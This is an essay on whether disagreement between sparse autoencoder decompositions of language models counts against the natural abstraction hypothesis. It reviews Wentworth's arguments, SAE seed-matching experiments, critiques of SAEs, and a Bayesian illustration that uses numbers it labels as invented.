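# Does disagreement between independently learned decompositions count against natural abstractions?

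## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the decompositions that disagree

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds, human and artificial, come to use roughly the same concepts because the structure of the world makes some ways of summarising it work better than others. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), has done the most to develop it. If the hypothesis is right, neural networks that have learned to predict text should each contain something close to the human concept of a tree or a percentage. Researchers have tools that break a network's internal activity into parts and show what each part responds to. But when they run such a tool twice, the two lists of parts often disagree.

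Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Each dictionary was a list of 32,768 features, where a feature is roughly a pattern of internal activity that the network uses repeatedly. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, and differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting values.

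Both dictionaries learned a feature for percent signs, but only one learned a feature for the abbreviated names of countries in US Supreme Court citations. The citation feature was a good one, in that a one-line description of it predicted which passages would activate it with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Overall, 42% of the features had a real counterpart in the other dictionary.

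The network was the same both times, so the disagreement can't come from the network, but it's less clear what the disagreement does show. Networks may have no fixed stock of concepts to find, which would count against the hypothesis. The dictionaries may just be poor tools for finding concepts. Or the content may be there and shared, with many equally good ways to divide it into parts.

### Why different minds might share concepts

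In the slides of Topos Institute's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of the information in a chunk of the world that is relevant far away from that chunk. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* uses a water bottle as an example. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, around 6 × 10²³, but you need only six numbers to know where it is and which way it's turned, plus a few more for the lid.

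Wentworth expects other minds to settle on those same few numbers for a physical reason. Things interact directly only with their neighbours, so the bottle can affect the far side of the room only through the air and furniture in between. Each step adds noise, which wipes out nearly all the detail about individual molecules. The only information that survives over a long distance is what each step passes on almost perfectly. (Wentworth's telephone theorem is a result to this effect.) A mind that needs to predict or influence distant things therefore has only these summaries to work with, whatever its goals and however it is built.

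That last step is the least rigorous. When the interviewer asked Wentworth which agents the hypothesis covers, he said the mathematics did not yet address that.

Another argument comes from how children learn words. A baby can learn the concept of an apple from seeing one and hearing "apple" once or twice. By Wentworth's rough count, there are about 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit, so finding the right rule by brute force would take around 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must already have a very short list of candidate concepts before it hears the word. Natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from, but so would evolution building human-specific categories into the brain. Studying babies can't distinguish these explanations, because all babies have the same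 kind of brain.

Machines make a better test, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, appeal to them as well. Neural networks contain a lot of structure that people can recognise, and engineers can graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks into one, which would be odd if each had its own private way of representing things. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent. They also admit that nothing guarantees it in general. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the point famous: two models can agree on every prediction and have completely different insides. (Natural latents, the subject of their paper, are summaries that meet a condition under which translation between two such models is certain to work.)

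The hypothesis matters for alignment because humans care about trees, windows and other people, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. If an AI system has its own concepts of the things humans care about, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside it, use them to tell what the system is representing, and state goals in terms of them. Shared concepts wouldn't make the system pursue the right goals, but they would make it much easier to specify those goals and check whether the system is pursuing them. Without shared concepts, every new system would need its own translation into human concepts, and researchers couldn't be sure that one exists.

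### Four claims about minds

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. One claim, which is only about the world, is that it abstracts well, meaning that large systems have small, useful summaries. Few people dispute this, because science could hardly work otherwise. The other claims are about minds and are labeled 1a to 1d in the literature.

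- 1a: Most minds draw their abstractions from the same fairly small body of information about the world. Each learns some subset of it.
- 1b: The abstractions they use are roughly discrete, like entries on a list, and don't shade into one another.
- 1c: Minds with general abilities can learn all of these abstractions, and so can learn each other's.
- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models are both among the minds that use them.

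A rotating gear shows how much 1b adds to 1a. One observer might track the gear's rotation speed ω, another its mass or its temperature T. To satisfy 1a, they only need to track quantities like these rather than the jiggling of one particular atom. But 1a also allows a mind to track a mixture such as ω^α × T^β, with any exponents α and β. Varying the exponents gives a continuous family of quantities, each keeping slightly different information, and all within the small body of information that 1a describes.

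Suppose Ann tracks ω and T, while Ben tracks u = ωT and v = ω/T. Ann's numbers determine Ben's by definition, and Ben's determine Ann's because uv = ω², u/v = T², and both ω and T are positive. Ann and Ben therefore have the same information about the gear and will make the same predictions, but they track no variable in common. If learners generally differed in this way, 1a would be true and 1b false.

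One plausible reason to expect real minds to be like Ann is that speed and temperature matter in different places. The neighbouring gear responds to ω whatever the temperature, and a hand on the metal responds mostly to T. Ben has to unmix u and v before he can predict either response. Ann's variables are therefore more convenient, though they carry the same information as Ben's. 1b does not require perfectly sharp boundaries, so minds with different needs may draw them in slightly different places, provided the differences are small enough to keep neighbouring concepts distinct.

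1c deals with minds whose subsets barely overlap. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but learns it from a handful of examples. A missing concept is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. An inability to learn the concept would be much stronger evidence, unless the concept is too detailed for a smaller mind to hold. 1d implies only that most of the abstractions humans use are natural, not that humans already use every natural abstraction.

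Two dictionaries that fail to match closely resemble Ann's and Ben's lists, so they challenge 1b first. How strong the challenge is depends on whether a dictionary really lists the network's own concepts, and to judge that we have to look at how the tools work.

### How researchers take a network apart

Each layer of a network responds to an input by producing a list of numbers, called the activation vector. A language model has one such vector per layer for every token. Trying to work out what each number stands for, neuron by neuron, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with its own combination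 of neurons, or direction in the space of activation vectors.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network whose job is to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and each f is a nonnegative number for how active its direction is on this input. A feature is one direction together with its activity. The SAE's encoder computes the f's, and its decoder stores the d's. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the layer had 512 neurons and the dictionary had 4,096 features.

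With more directions than neurons, there are infinitely many ways to write the same x as a sum. Training favors sums that are close to x and use only a few directions. The objective doesn't measure whether those directions match concepts or how the rest of the network uses x. Researchers hope that a short sum will also be meaningful, and often it is. But Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description applied afterward.

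Probes instead start from a concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a sentence is in French. The researcher collects labelled examples and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation vector. A probe can show that information about the chosen concept is present in a form that a simple classifier can use, but it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought of.

SAEs and probes both deal with what a network represents at one point. A circuit is a piece of the network's computation, made up of features and the weighted connections between them, which together carry out some behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining window features at the top of an image patch with wheel features at the bottom.

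The same essay set out the universality hypothesis, as it is known in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis but differs in scope. Universality is mainly a claim about artificial networks, with the hope that it extends to brains, and it covers circuits as well as the concepts they compute. Two networks could both have the concept of a car but build it from unrelated circuits, which would count against universality of circuits but not against 1a. Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. Olah and colleagues also allowed for possibilities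 between these two.

### Three kinds of comparison

Before anyone can say that two dictionaries disagree, they need a rule for when two features count as the same. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one has no special relation to feature 12 in the other, and every feature has to compete for a partner among all of them. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions d and e:

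cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (|d| |e|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers commonly count two directions as a match when their cosine is 0.7 or above, which is an angle of about 46 degrees or less. That threshold would be lax in two dimensions, but Pythia 160M's activation vectors have 768. In a space that large, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so chance doesn't explain a cosine of 0.7.

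Paulo and Belrose added further conditions for counting a feature as shared. They paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature had to get the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead would have given practically the same number of shared features.

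The share of features that match depends far more on the setup than on the pairing rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, strict matches rose from 2% of features at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The 42% figure therefore depends on the setup, even within Pythia.

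All of these experiments compare two decompositions of one network, changing only the SAE's seed or training. This makes them a good test of SAEs but an indirect test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about agreement between different minds and each experiment studies only one.

A closer test compares two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starts. Cosine similarity can't compare their features, because their neurons are not in matching order and a direction in one network means nothing in the other. Bricken and colleagues instead ran both networks on the same text, recorded each feature's activity at every token, and paired it with the most strongly correlated feature in the other network. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for single neurons. Bricken and colleagues called this "the most minimal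 version of universality one could hope for".

Two features that fire together are not necessarily the same feature. Both networks had a feature for Arabic script, and the two were active on nearly the same tokens (a correlation of 0.91), but their direct effects on the next-token prediction correlated at only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of that gap to noise on tokens that were never likely to come next. A more awkward problem is that each network had its own SAE, with its own seed. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether a feature without a partner reflects a difference between the networks or just the sort of difference that two SAEs show on a single network.

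When networks with different architectures learn the same feature, a shared architecture can't explain the agreement, though shared training data still might. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. Olah and colleagues called the evidence anecdotal and worried that two detectors can correlate but differ in important ways, as a fur detector and a dog detector would.

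Newer work on circuits gives mixed evidence. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studies how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family share a very consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) write the relevant signal. Other families do the task in a visibly different way, with the information appearing much earlier and spread over many components. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features are typically enough to recover 89 to 98% of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both. Its method trains one decomposition on both models together, so it can show that a common description exists, but decompositions learned independently might still differ.

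## The view that disagreement counts against natural abstractions

The most direct reading of the mismatched dictionaries is that they are bad news for the hypothesis. Nobody seems to have published the argument for this reading from beginning to end, but its parts are all in print. Put together, they go like this:

1. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, minds that learn about the same world should end up with roughly the same concepts.
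2. Defenders of the hypothesis treat agreement between neural networks as evidence for it.
3. If finding agreement should make you more confident, failing to find it should make you less confident.
4. Independently learned decompositions often fail to agree.

So the mismatches should lower our confidence in the hypothesis. This conclusion is modest, since it leaves open how far confidence should fall, and a defender can't answer it just by showing that the hypothesis might still be true. The argument is weakest at its last step, because the decompositions that disagree mostly come from a single network.

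### What the hypothesis predicts

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike, and that the structure of the world has little to do with it.

A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, someone on North Sentinel Island who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and a tarantula can't learn what Bulgaria is. A defender of natural abstractions can attribute these cases to differences in senses, surroundings and brain capacity, respectively. But each explanation adds a condition that two minds must meet before the hypothesis applies to them. Harwood adds similar goals as another condition, and points out that the hypothesis is then uncomfortably close to saying that identical systems have identical concepts.

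To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. Player A scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Player B scores for black squares in the middle 4-by-4 block and white squares around the rim. The players are otherwise identical, and both must keep their programs short, so neither can store a separate instruction for every square. Harwood guesses that A would learn "top half" and "bottom half", and B would learn "middle" and "rim". This is plausible, although the game is only a thought experiment.

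These concepts differ more deeply than Ann's and Ben's variables did, because they don't carry the same information. In the game, the middle block contains 8 of the 18 squares in the top half and 8 of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help you predict whether it is in the middle.

The game shows that goals can shape concepts, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis because the grid has no structure to learn. Each round starts from a random configuration, so no square carries information about any other. Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of the information that is relevant far away, and this grid has no such information. The halves and the rim come entirely from the scoring rules. Someone replying to the post proposed a better version, in which both players share a grid. A then has to predict B's moves, and since B cares about the rim, A has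 a reason to learn "rim" whatever A's own goals are.

Defenders have a stronger case with a gas. Even if you care only about where one particular molecule will be, after a short time you can't predict its position any better than pressure, volume and temperature would let you, because collisions magnify any small error in what you know about the molecules. So this unusual goal doesn't give you a better set of variables. Defenders concede that the right summary depends on what an observer can measure, but they reply that capable observers extend their senses, as humans did when they built instruments for infrared and radio.

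Being able to learn a concept is also different from using it by default. Humans can learn what a honeybee's waggle dance means, and a defender could count that as support for 1c, the claim that general minds can learn each other's abstractions. Harwood seems right to reply that this took years of study by people who set out to understand bees, and that "converge" is a misleading word for it. If the hypothesis is only about what minds could learn with effort, then comparing the concepts two minds currently use gives only weak evidence for or against it.

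### What would count as evidence against it

In conversations about the hypothesis, Harwood would say that many systems don't seem to share abstractions. The other person would agree, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without treating this as a problem. Another critic objects to the word "most" in "most cognitive systems". Nobody has said exactly which systems make up the population, so a defender can always treat a pair that disagrees as an exception.

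Harwood then asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis. One commenter answered that if different AI systems did not converge in how they represent reality, that would be evidence against the hypothesis and perhaps even disprove it. The commenter expected the hypothesis to hold only under a restricted set of assumptions, but was unsure how restricted.

A defender went through Harwood's conditions in more detail, agreeing that environments have to be mostly the same. The defender said that senses can differ, although minds with very different senses need to be more capable before they converge. Goals and training pressures can differ too, and the defender called a failure to converge when they do "one of the most canonical things which would falsify NAH" (the natural abstraction hypothesis). The defender also stood by 1a and 1b: limited minds may use different subsets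 of the natural abstractions, but we shouldn't find minds using a continuum of them.

This is a real prediction, but it applies only if the goals and pressures reward general-purpose abilities and the system actually acquires them. Defenders argue that a mind could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating everything at the quantum level, but that this might take exponentially more computation. A narrow system might get by on crude shortcuts that wouldn't work for a general one, and nobody has said how general a system must be for the prediction to apply. Pythia 160M, the network behind the 42% figure, is tiny by current standards, so a defender could reasonably say that its concepts don't count. But then agreement between networks of that size doesn't count either, so defenders have to say which systems qualify before they see the results.

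Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood prompted the post, suggested a way to replace the word "most" with something measurable. Perhaps a small change in a system's goals changes its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Harwood liked the idea but knew of no work that had developed it. Developing it would require a measure of distance between goals and another between sets of abstractions. Researchers comparing dictionaries are already trying to build something close to the second.

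Disagreement is hardest to explain away when networks differ only in their seed. Such networks share an architecture, training data and an objective, so they meet all of Harwood's conditions. If they had really learned different concepts, no unmet condition could explain the difference. But Harwood's own view also predicts agreement here, because the learners are nearly identical. Disagreement would therefore be a problem for both Harwood's view and natural abstractions, and would favour a third view, that a network's concepts depend heavily on accidents of training.

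### Whether agreement supports the hypothesis

Defenders do cite agreement. Besides the grafting and merging of networks, Wentworth and Lorell point to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that models are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality. *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* reports that image networks with varied architectures and objectives represent natural images along a shared set of dimensions. A LessWrong post called this result "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

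*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, compares shared concepts to the shared body shape of sharks and dolphins. Both animals became streamlined because they needed to move quickly through water. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and octopuses, which live in the same water but have no backbone, look nothing like sharks. Networks may likewise share concepts because they face similar pressures and learn from similar data, and they might stop sharing them if the architecture or the training changed.

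The essay's main example comes from image classifiers. A standard classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples as people do, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make it classify the image as a toaster with high confidence, while people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. Fooling those classifiers took changes that make sense to people, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that it looks like a snowy mountain. The essay concludes that humanlike visual concepts depend on a constraint in the architecture as well as on the images. The example also shows that agreement can be shallow, because a test on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong with the standard classifier.

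A commenter objected that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because any learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. Another pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physical laws of flight, so the structure of the world can itself explain convergent evolution. This narrows the dispute to how much else the learners must have in common. The abstractions are natural in the sense Wentworth cares about if good prediction and limited resources are enough to produce them, but only in a much weaker sense if the learners also need a particular architecture or training on human text. Agreement between two networks that share all of these things doesn't show which of these is true.

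Philosophers have raised a related worry about Huh and colleagues' work. *Reality and Practice* accepts that the networks are converging but argues that the method compares only relations between data points, and that the networks converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* likewise argues that evidence of alignment isn't enough for strong metaphysical conclusions. The agreement still has some value as evidence, but if the data are human photographs and writing, networks could match each other by matching how people see and describe the world, and a mind that learned some other way might not match them.

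### The argument from physics

Physics gives a reason to think that different kinds of data could lead to different concepts. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together smoothly. For example, ray optics treats light as straight lines, and wave optics should turn into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a swimming pool, ray optics predicts infinite brightness. At short but finite wavelengths, fine fringes appear there instead, and physicists need ideas from both theories to describe them. If each scale has its own objects and causes, there may be no single list of abstractions for every mind to converge on. Today's networks learn mostly from records of the human-sized world, and a network trained only on quantum simulations might not learn the concept of a chair.

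Critics make this argument even about gases, the example that defenders of the hypothesis favour. Before physicists can define the entropy of a gas by counting its microscopic states, they have to choose how to group those states, and the microscopic laws don't determine that choice. Also, a gas of molecules and a gas of photons both have temperatures, though nothing at the microscopic level plays the same role in both.

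The temperature example seems to help the defenders, because a natural abstraction should work regardless of what a system is made of, and temperature works equally well for molecules and photons. The choice of grouping is a better objection, but an observer who wants to make predictions can't choose freely, because chaos quickly makes most groupings useless. As for the different scales, people have learned both ray optics and wave optics, and use whichever suits the problem. That fits with 1c and with the idea that different minds use different parts of one long list. Differences in scale would threaten 1b, the claim that abstractions are roughly discrete, if concepts changed gradually from one scale to the next, because such concepts wouldn't form a list.

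The argument from physics doesn't explain why two dictionaries disagree, since both were learned from the same network, trained on one collection of text, and so had the same scale and data. The argument does make agreement between today's networks weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because they all learn from the same narrow part of the world, but it isn't evidence that they disagree.

### Why the absence of agreement matters

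If agreement between independently learned decompositions counts for natural abstractions, then disagreement counts against them. This follows from probability theory. Your confidence before a test must equal the average of your possible confidences afterwards, weighted by how likely you think each result is, so if one result would raise your confidence, the other must lower it.

When a hypothesis makes agreement very likely, agreement is only weak evidence for it, while disagreement is strong evidence against it. This favours the critics, because defenders who say that convergence is the default should lose more confidence from a clear failure to converge than they gain from another success.

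However, the rule applies to one test at a time, and the two sides are citing different tests. Huh and colleagues compared how networks arrange data points relative to each other, while Paulo and Belrose counted matching directions in two dictionaries. Both results can be true. If you redraw the grid lines on a map at an angle, the distances between towns stay the same, so the old and new maps would match perfectly on a test of distances but not on a test of grid lines. So the mismatch between dictionaries doesn't show that networks fail the test defenders were citing.

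Critics can reply that defenders would have cited matching dictionaries as evidence for the hypothesis if researchers had found them. That is probably true, and if so, the mismatch should count somewhat against it. How much depends on how strongly the hypothesis implied that the dictionaries would match.

The rule applies more clearly when someone repeats the kind of test defenders use and finds less agreement. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that researchers who corrected for biases in the usual similarity measures found consistent evidence of local convergence but not of global alignment. Anyone who became more confident in natural abstractions because earlier results showed global agreement should give up some of that added confidence, though the evidence of local agreement remains.

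### From two dictionaries to two minds

Dictionaries disagree substantially even in larger models. In Llama 3 8B, a language model about fifty times the size of Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of roughly 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so this figure doesn't measure how far two minds differ in their concepts.

Disagreement between two dictionaries learned from the same network does not by itself count against natural abstractions. The argument needs an extra premise about how a dictionary relates to the network's concepts. The most obvious premise is that each dictionary lists those concepts completely and accurately, but the disagreement is evidence against this, since two such lists would match.

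Another possible explanation is that the network has no fixed list of concepts, so each dictionary imposes its own. Paulo and Belrose set out to test the assumptions that a network has a unique, objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Following a 2024 critique by Smith, they saw these assumptions behind many researchers' hopes for SAEs. They concluded that an SAE's features are better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" than as a complete list of what the model truly uses. Their result is strong evidence that the two assumptions aren't both true. But we can't tell from it which one is false, and only the failure of the first would be a problem for natural abstractions.

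Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who was giving a personal view, doubts the first assumption for reasons that don't depend on seeds. He accepts that networks represent many recognisable things as directions, but he doubts that everything a network does can be reduced to a list of such directions, each with a simple meaning.

It is hard to say what would belong on the list. "Dog", for example, could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six features (red, blue, green, circle, triangle, square). A larger dictionary might instead have nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both describe the same inputs, but a matching rule could easily give them a low similarity score.

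Some parts of a computation may also have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A system can also represent something without storing it as a separate item. When the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another because a long search favoured it, the reason may not be stored anywhere in the network. Smith calls this "tacit representation", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

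If Smith is right, dictionaries are worse evidence about a network's concepts, so their disagreement matters less. The lack of a fixed list would not by itself show that 1b is false, because a network can have a concept without storing it as a separate part. Two chess programs could both have the concept of how a knight moves without either having a direction for it. The network in the example can tell red from blue whether we describe it with six features or nine. To show that 1b is false, critics would need to find minds whose concepts have different boundaries, for example minds that generalise differently from the same few examples. Smith's argument only gives reasons to doubt that a catalogue of features will be complete.

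The percentage of matched features also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mismatch. A dictionary may leave a concept out, as seems to have happened with the feature for country names in court citations. Paulo and Belrose infer that any single run probably misses a number of interpretable features. Defenders have no reason to worry about such gaps, because a longer list could fill them. A dictionary may also divide the same content differently, as Ben did with the gear. If networks themselves did that, it would count against 1b. Most of the poorly matched features had low or average scores for how well a description predicted their activity, so some of them may not be concepts at all.

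Comparing two separately trained networks is closer to comparing two minds, but some of the mismatch may still come from a difference in coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that networks trained on identical tasks from different seeds computed the same function, but their internal directions differed by what looked like a random rotation.

The critics' argument would be much stronger if it relied only on the disagreement that remains after subtracting what the tools themselves produce. If two SAEs trained on one network shared 42% of their features, and two SAEs trained on different networks shared 40% by the same measure, almost all of the mismatch would occur even within a single network and would count little against the hypothesis. If the second figure were 10%, differences between the networks would have to explain the extra mismatch, and defenders would have to show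 that it came from gaps or coordinates rather than from different concepts.

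## The view that disagreement counts only against the methods

Defenders of natural abstractions can accept every figure from the SAE experiments and still deny that they have much bearing on the hypothesis. The two dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared came from the same network, with the same concepts, so the mismatch can't be a disagreement between two networks.

The runs differed only in the SAE's random starting values. Training changes a dictionary in small steps that each reduce the error a little, and it settles at a point where no small step reduces the error further. An SAE's objective is non-convex and has many such points, and the starting values determine which one a run reaches. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch to this, though they add that one might have expected these points to have more features in common.

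In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tracked the explained variance of an SAE as it trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model. Explained variance is 1 if the SAE reproduces the activation vectors perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average. After 5% of the training steps it had reached 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, yet most of the dictionary's directions were still close to their random starting points. An SAE can apparently reach most of its final explained variance without moving its features very far, and features that don't move far will depend on the seed.

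### One experiment, two assumptions

Early in the twentieth century, the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

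Suppose researchers train two networks separately, fit an SAE to each, and find that the features don't match. They expected a match because they assumed that the networks share concepts and that an SAE recovers a network's real concepts. The mismatch shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. A defender of natural abstractions will say the false one is the assumption about SAEs.

When two SAE dictionaries are trained on the same network, the natural abstraction hypothesis has little bearing on whether they should match. If SAEs listed a network's concepts accurately, the two dictionaries would match perfectly even if no other mind would ever use those concepts. Whether they match is therefore poor evidence for or against natural abstractions.

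*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives reasons to doubt SAEs that have nothing to do with seeds. It argues that methods like SAEs are likely to produce "features of the activations", which help to describe the statistics of the activation vectors, rather than "features of the model", which the network's own computations use. In one of the post's examples, activation vectors lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE might describe the curve with 500 features, each covering a tiny segment, although the network treats it as a combination of a few directions. There is no particular reason for two SAEs to divide the curve in the same places, so their features could match badly even though the network represents the curve in one definite way.

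*Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence for SAE features, makes the related complaint that an SAE constructs its features, so the measurement isn't independent of what it measures.

Wentworth has a similar worry about experiments in general. When critics objected that years of theory had led to so few major experiments, he replied that he had lots of evidence for a rough version of natural abstraction, though not all of it was easy to show to others. But the details he was still working out were the ones where "it's hard to tell whether we're measuring the right thing". This worry is reasonable, and the SAE results give more reason for it, but it applies just as much to the evidence that Wentworth finds convincing.

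### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature with a clear meaning is evidence that the network learned a concept with that meaning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything, and checked whether the features looked less meaningful than those from trained networks.

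They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained network
- a network with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
- a network randomised in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network) and the matching output weights
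- the network as it was before training began
- a control, in which the weights were the trained ones but each token entered as fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different vector every time

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each SAE, and a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a short description of each feature from passages that activated it. Given the description and a passage with certain tokens marked, the same model judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

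The scores for random networks were far closer to those for trained networks than to those for the control. This held across model sizes and layers, and the usual measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activation vectors showed broadly the same pattern. Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with more training data, a billion tokens, and found similar results.

For example, one feature from a fully randomised network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and in Tony Stark. Llama generated the description nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something", but the feature was responding to a single token. A random network still turns the same token into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can detect that similarity.

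The same point follows from simple algebra. Suppose the vectors entering a network are already sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z is still the same list of mostly zeros. An SAE could recover this structure from the output even though W contains no learned information. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found hints in small simulations that these steps can make the vectors look even sparser.

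But the random networks' features were much simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but not in random ones. Some features of trained networks were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with a random version of their one-layer model. Many of its features were for single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result doesn't mean SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained networks.

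So legibility alone doesn't show that a network learned a concept. This applies to some of the features the dictionaries share as well as to those they don't. Both Pythia dictionaries contained a feature for percent signs, which you might well get from random weights. Only one contained a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, which seems to depend on context and would probably be harder to get that way. Defenders therefore shouldn't assume that the shared features are the real concepts and the unshared ones are junk.

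### A calculation with invented numbers

How much a mismatch between two separately trained networks should lower your confidence in natural abstractions depends on the tool used. The numbers here are invented to illustrate this.

Start with a confidence of 0.5. Suppose the tool is reliable, so that a mismatch has a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. After a mismatch, your confidence should be:

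(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18

Now suppose the tool is unreliable and usually gives a mismatch even when the networks share their concepts, so that the 0.2 becomes 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.425 / 0.875, or about 0.49. The mismatch barely changes the probability, because you expected one either way.

For a match, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 with the reliable tool, and 0.15 and 0.1 with the unreliable one.

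| Tool | Chance of mismatch if hypothesis true | Chance of mismatch if false | Confidence after a mismatch | Confidence after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Unreliable | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

If you think SAEs are too unreliable for a mismatch to matter, then agreement between two dictionaries also counts for less, and you have to accept 0.60 instead of 0.89 when they agree. A defender can't dismiss the 42% match on Pythia as an artefact of SAEs and then give full weight to the correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues found between two networks, because that figure also came from SAEs.

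With these numbers, a match from the unreliable tool still raises confidence more than a mismatch lowers it. But I wouldn't rely on this asymmetry, because it comes entirely from the small difference between 0.15 and 0.1.

 If random quirks of text produced matches just as often when the hypothesis was false, a match would carry no information at all.

The discount applies to each tool separately. Wentworth and Lorell's point about grafting and merging networks doesn't rely on SAEs, so discounting SAE results doesn't weaken it, although grafting and merging need their own checks.

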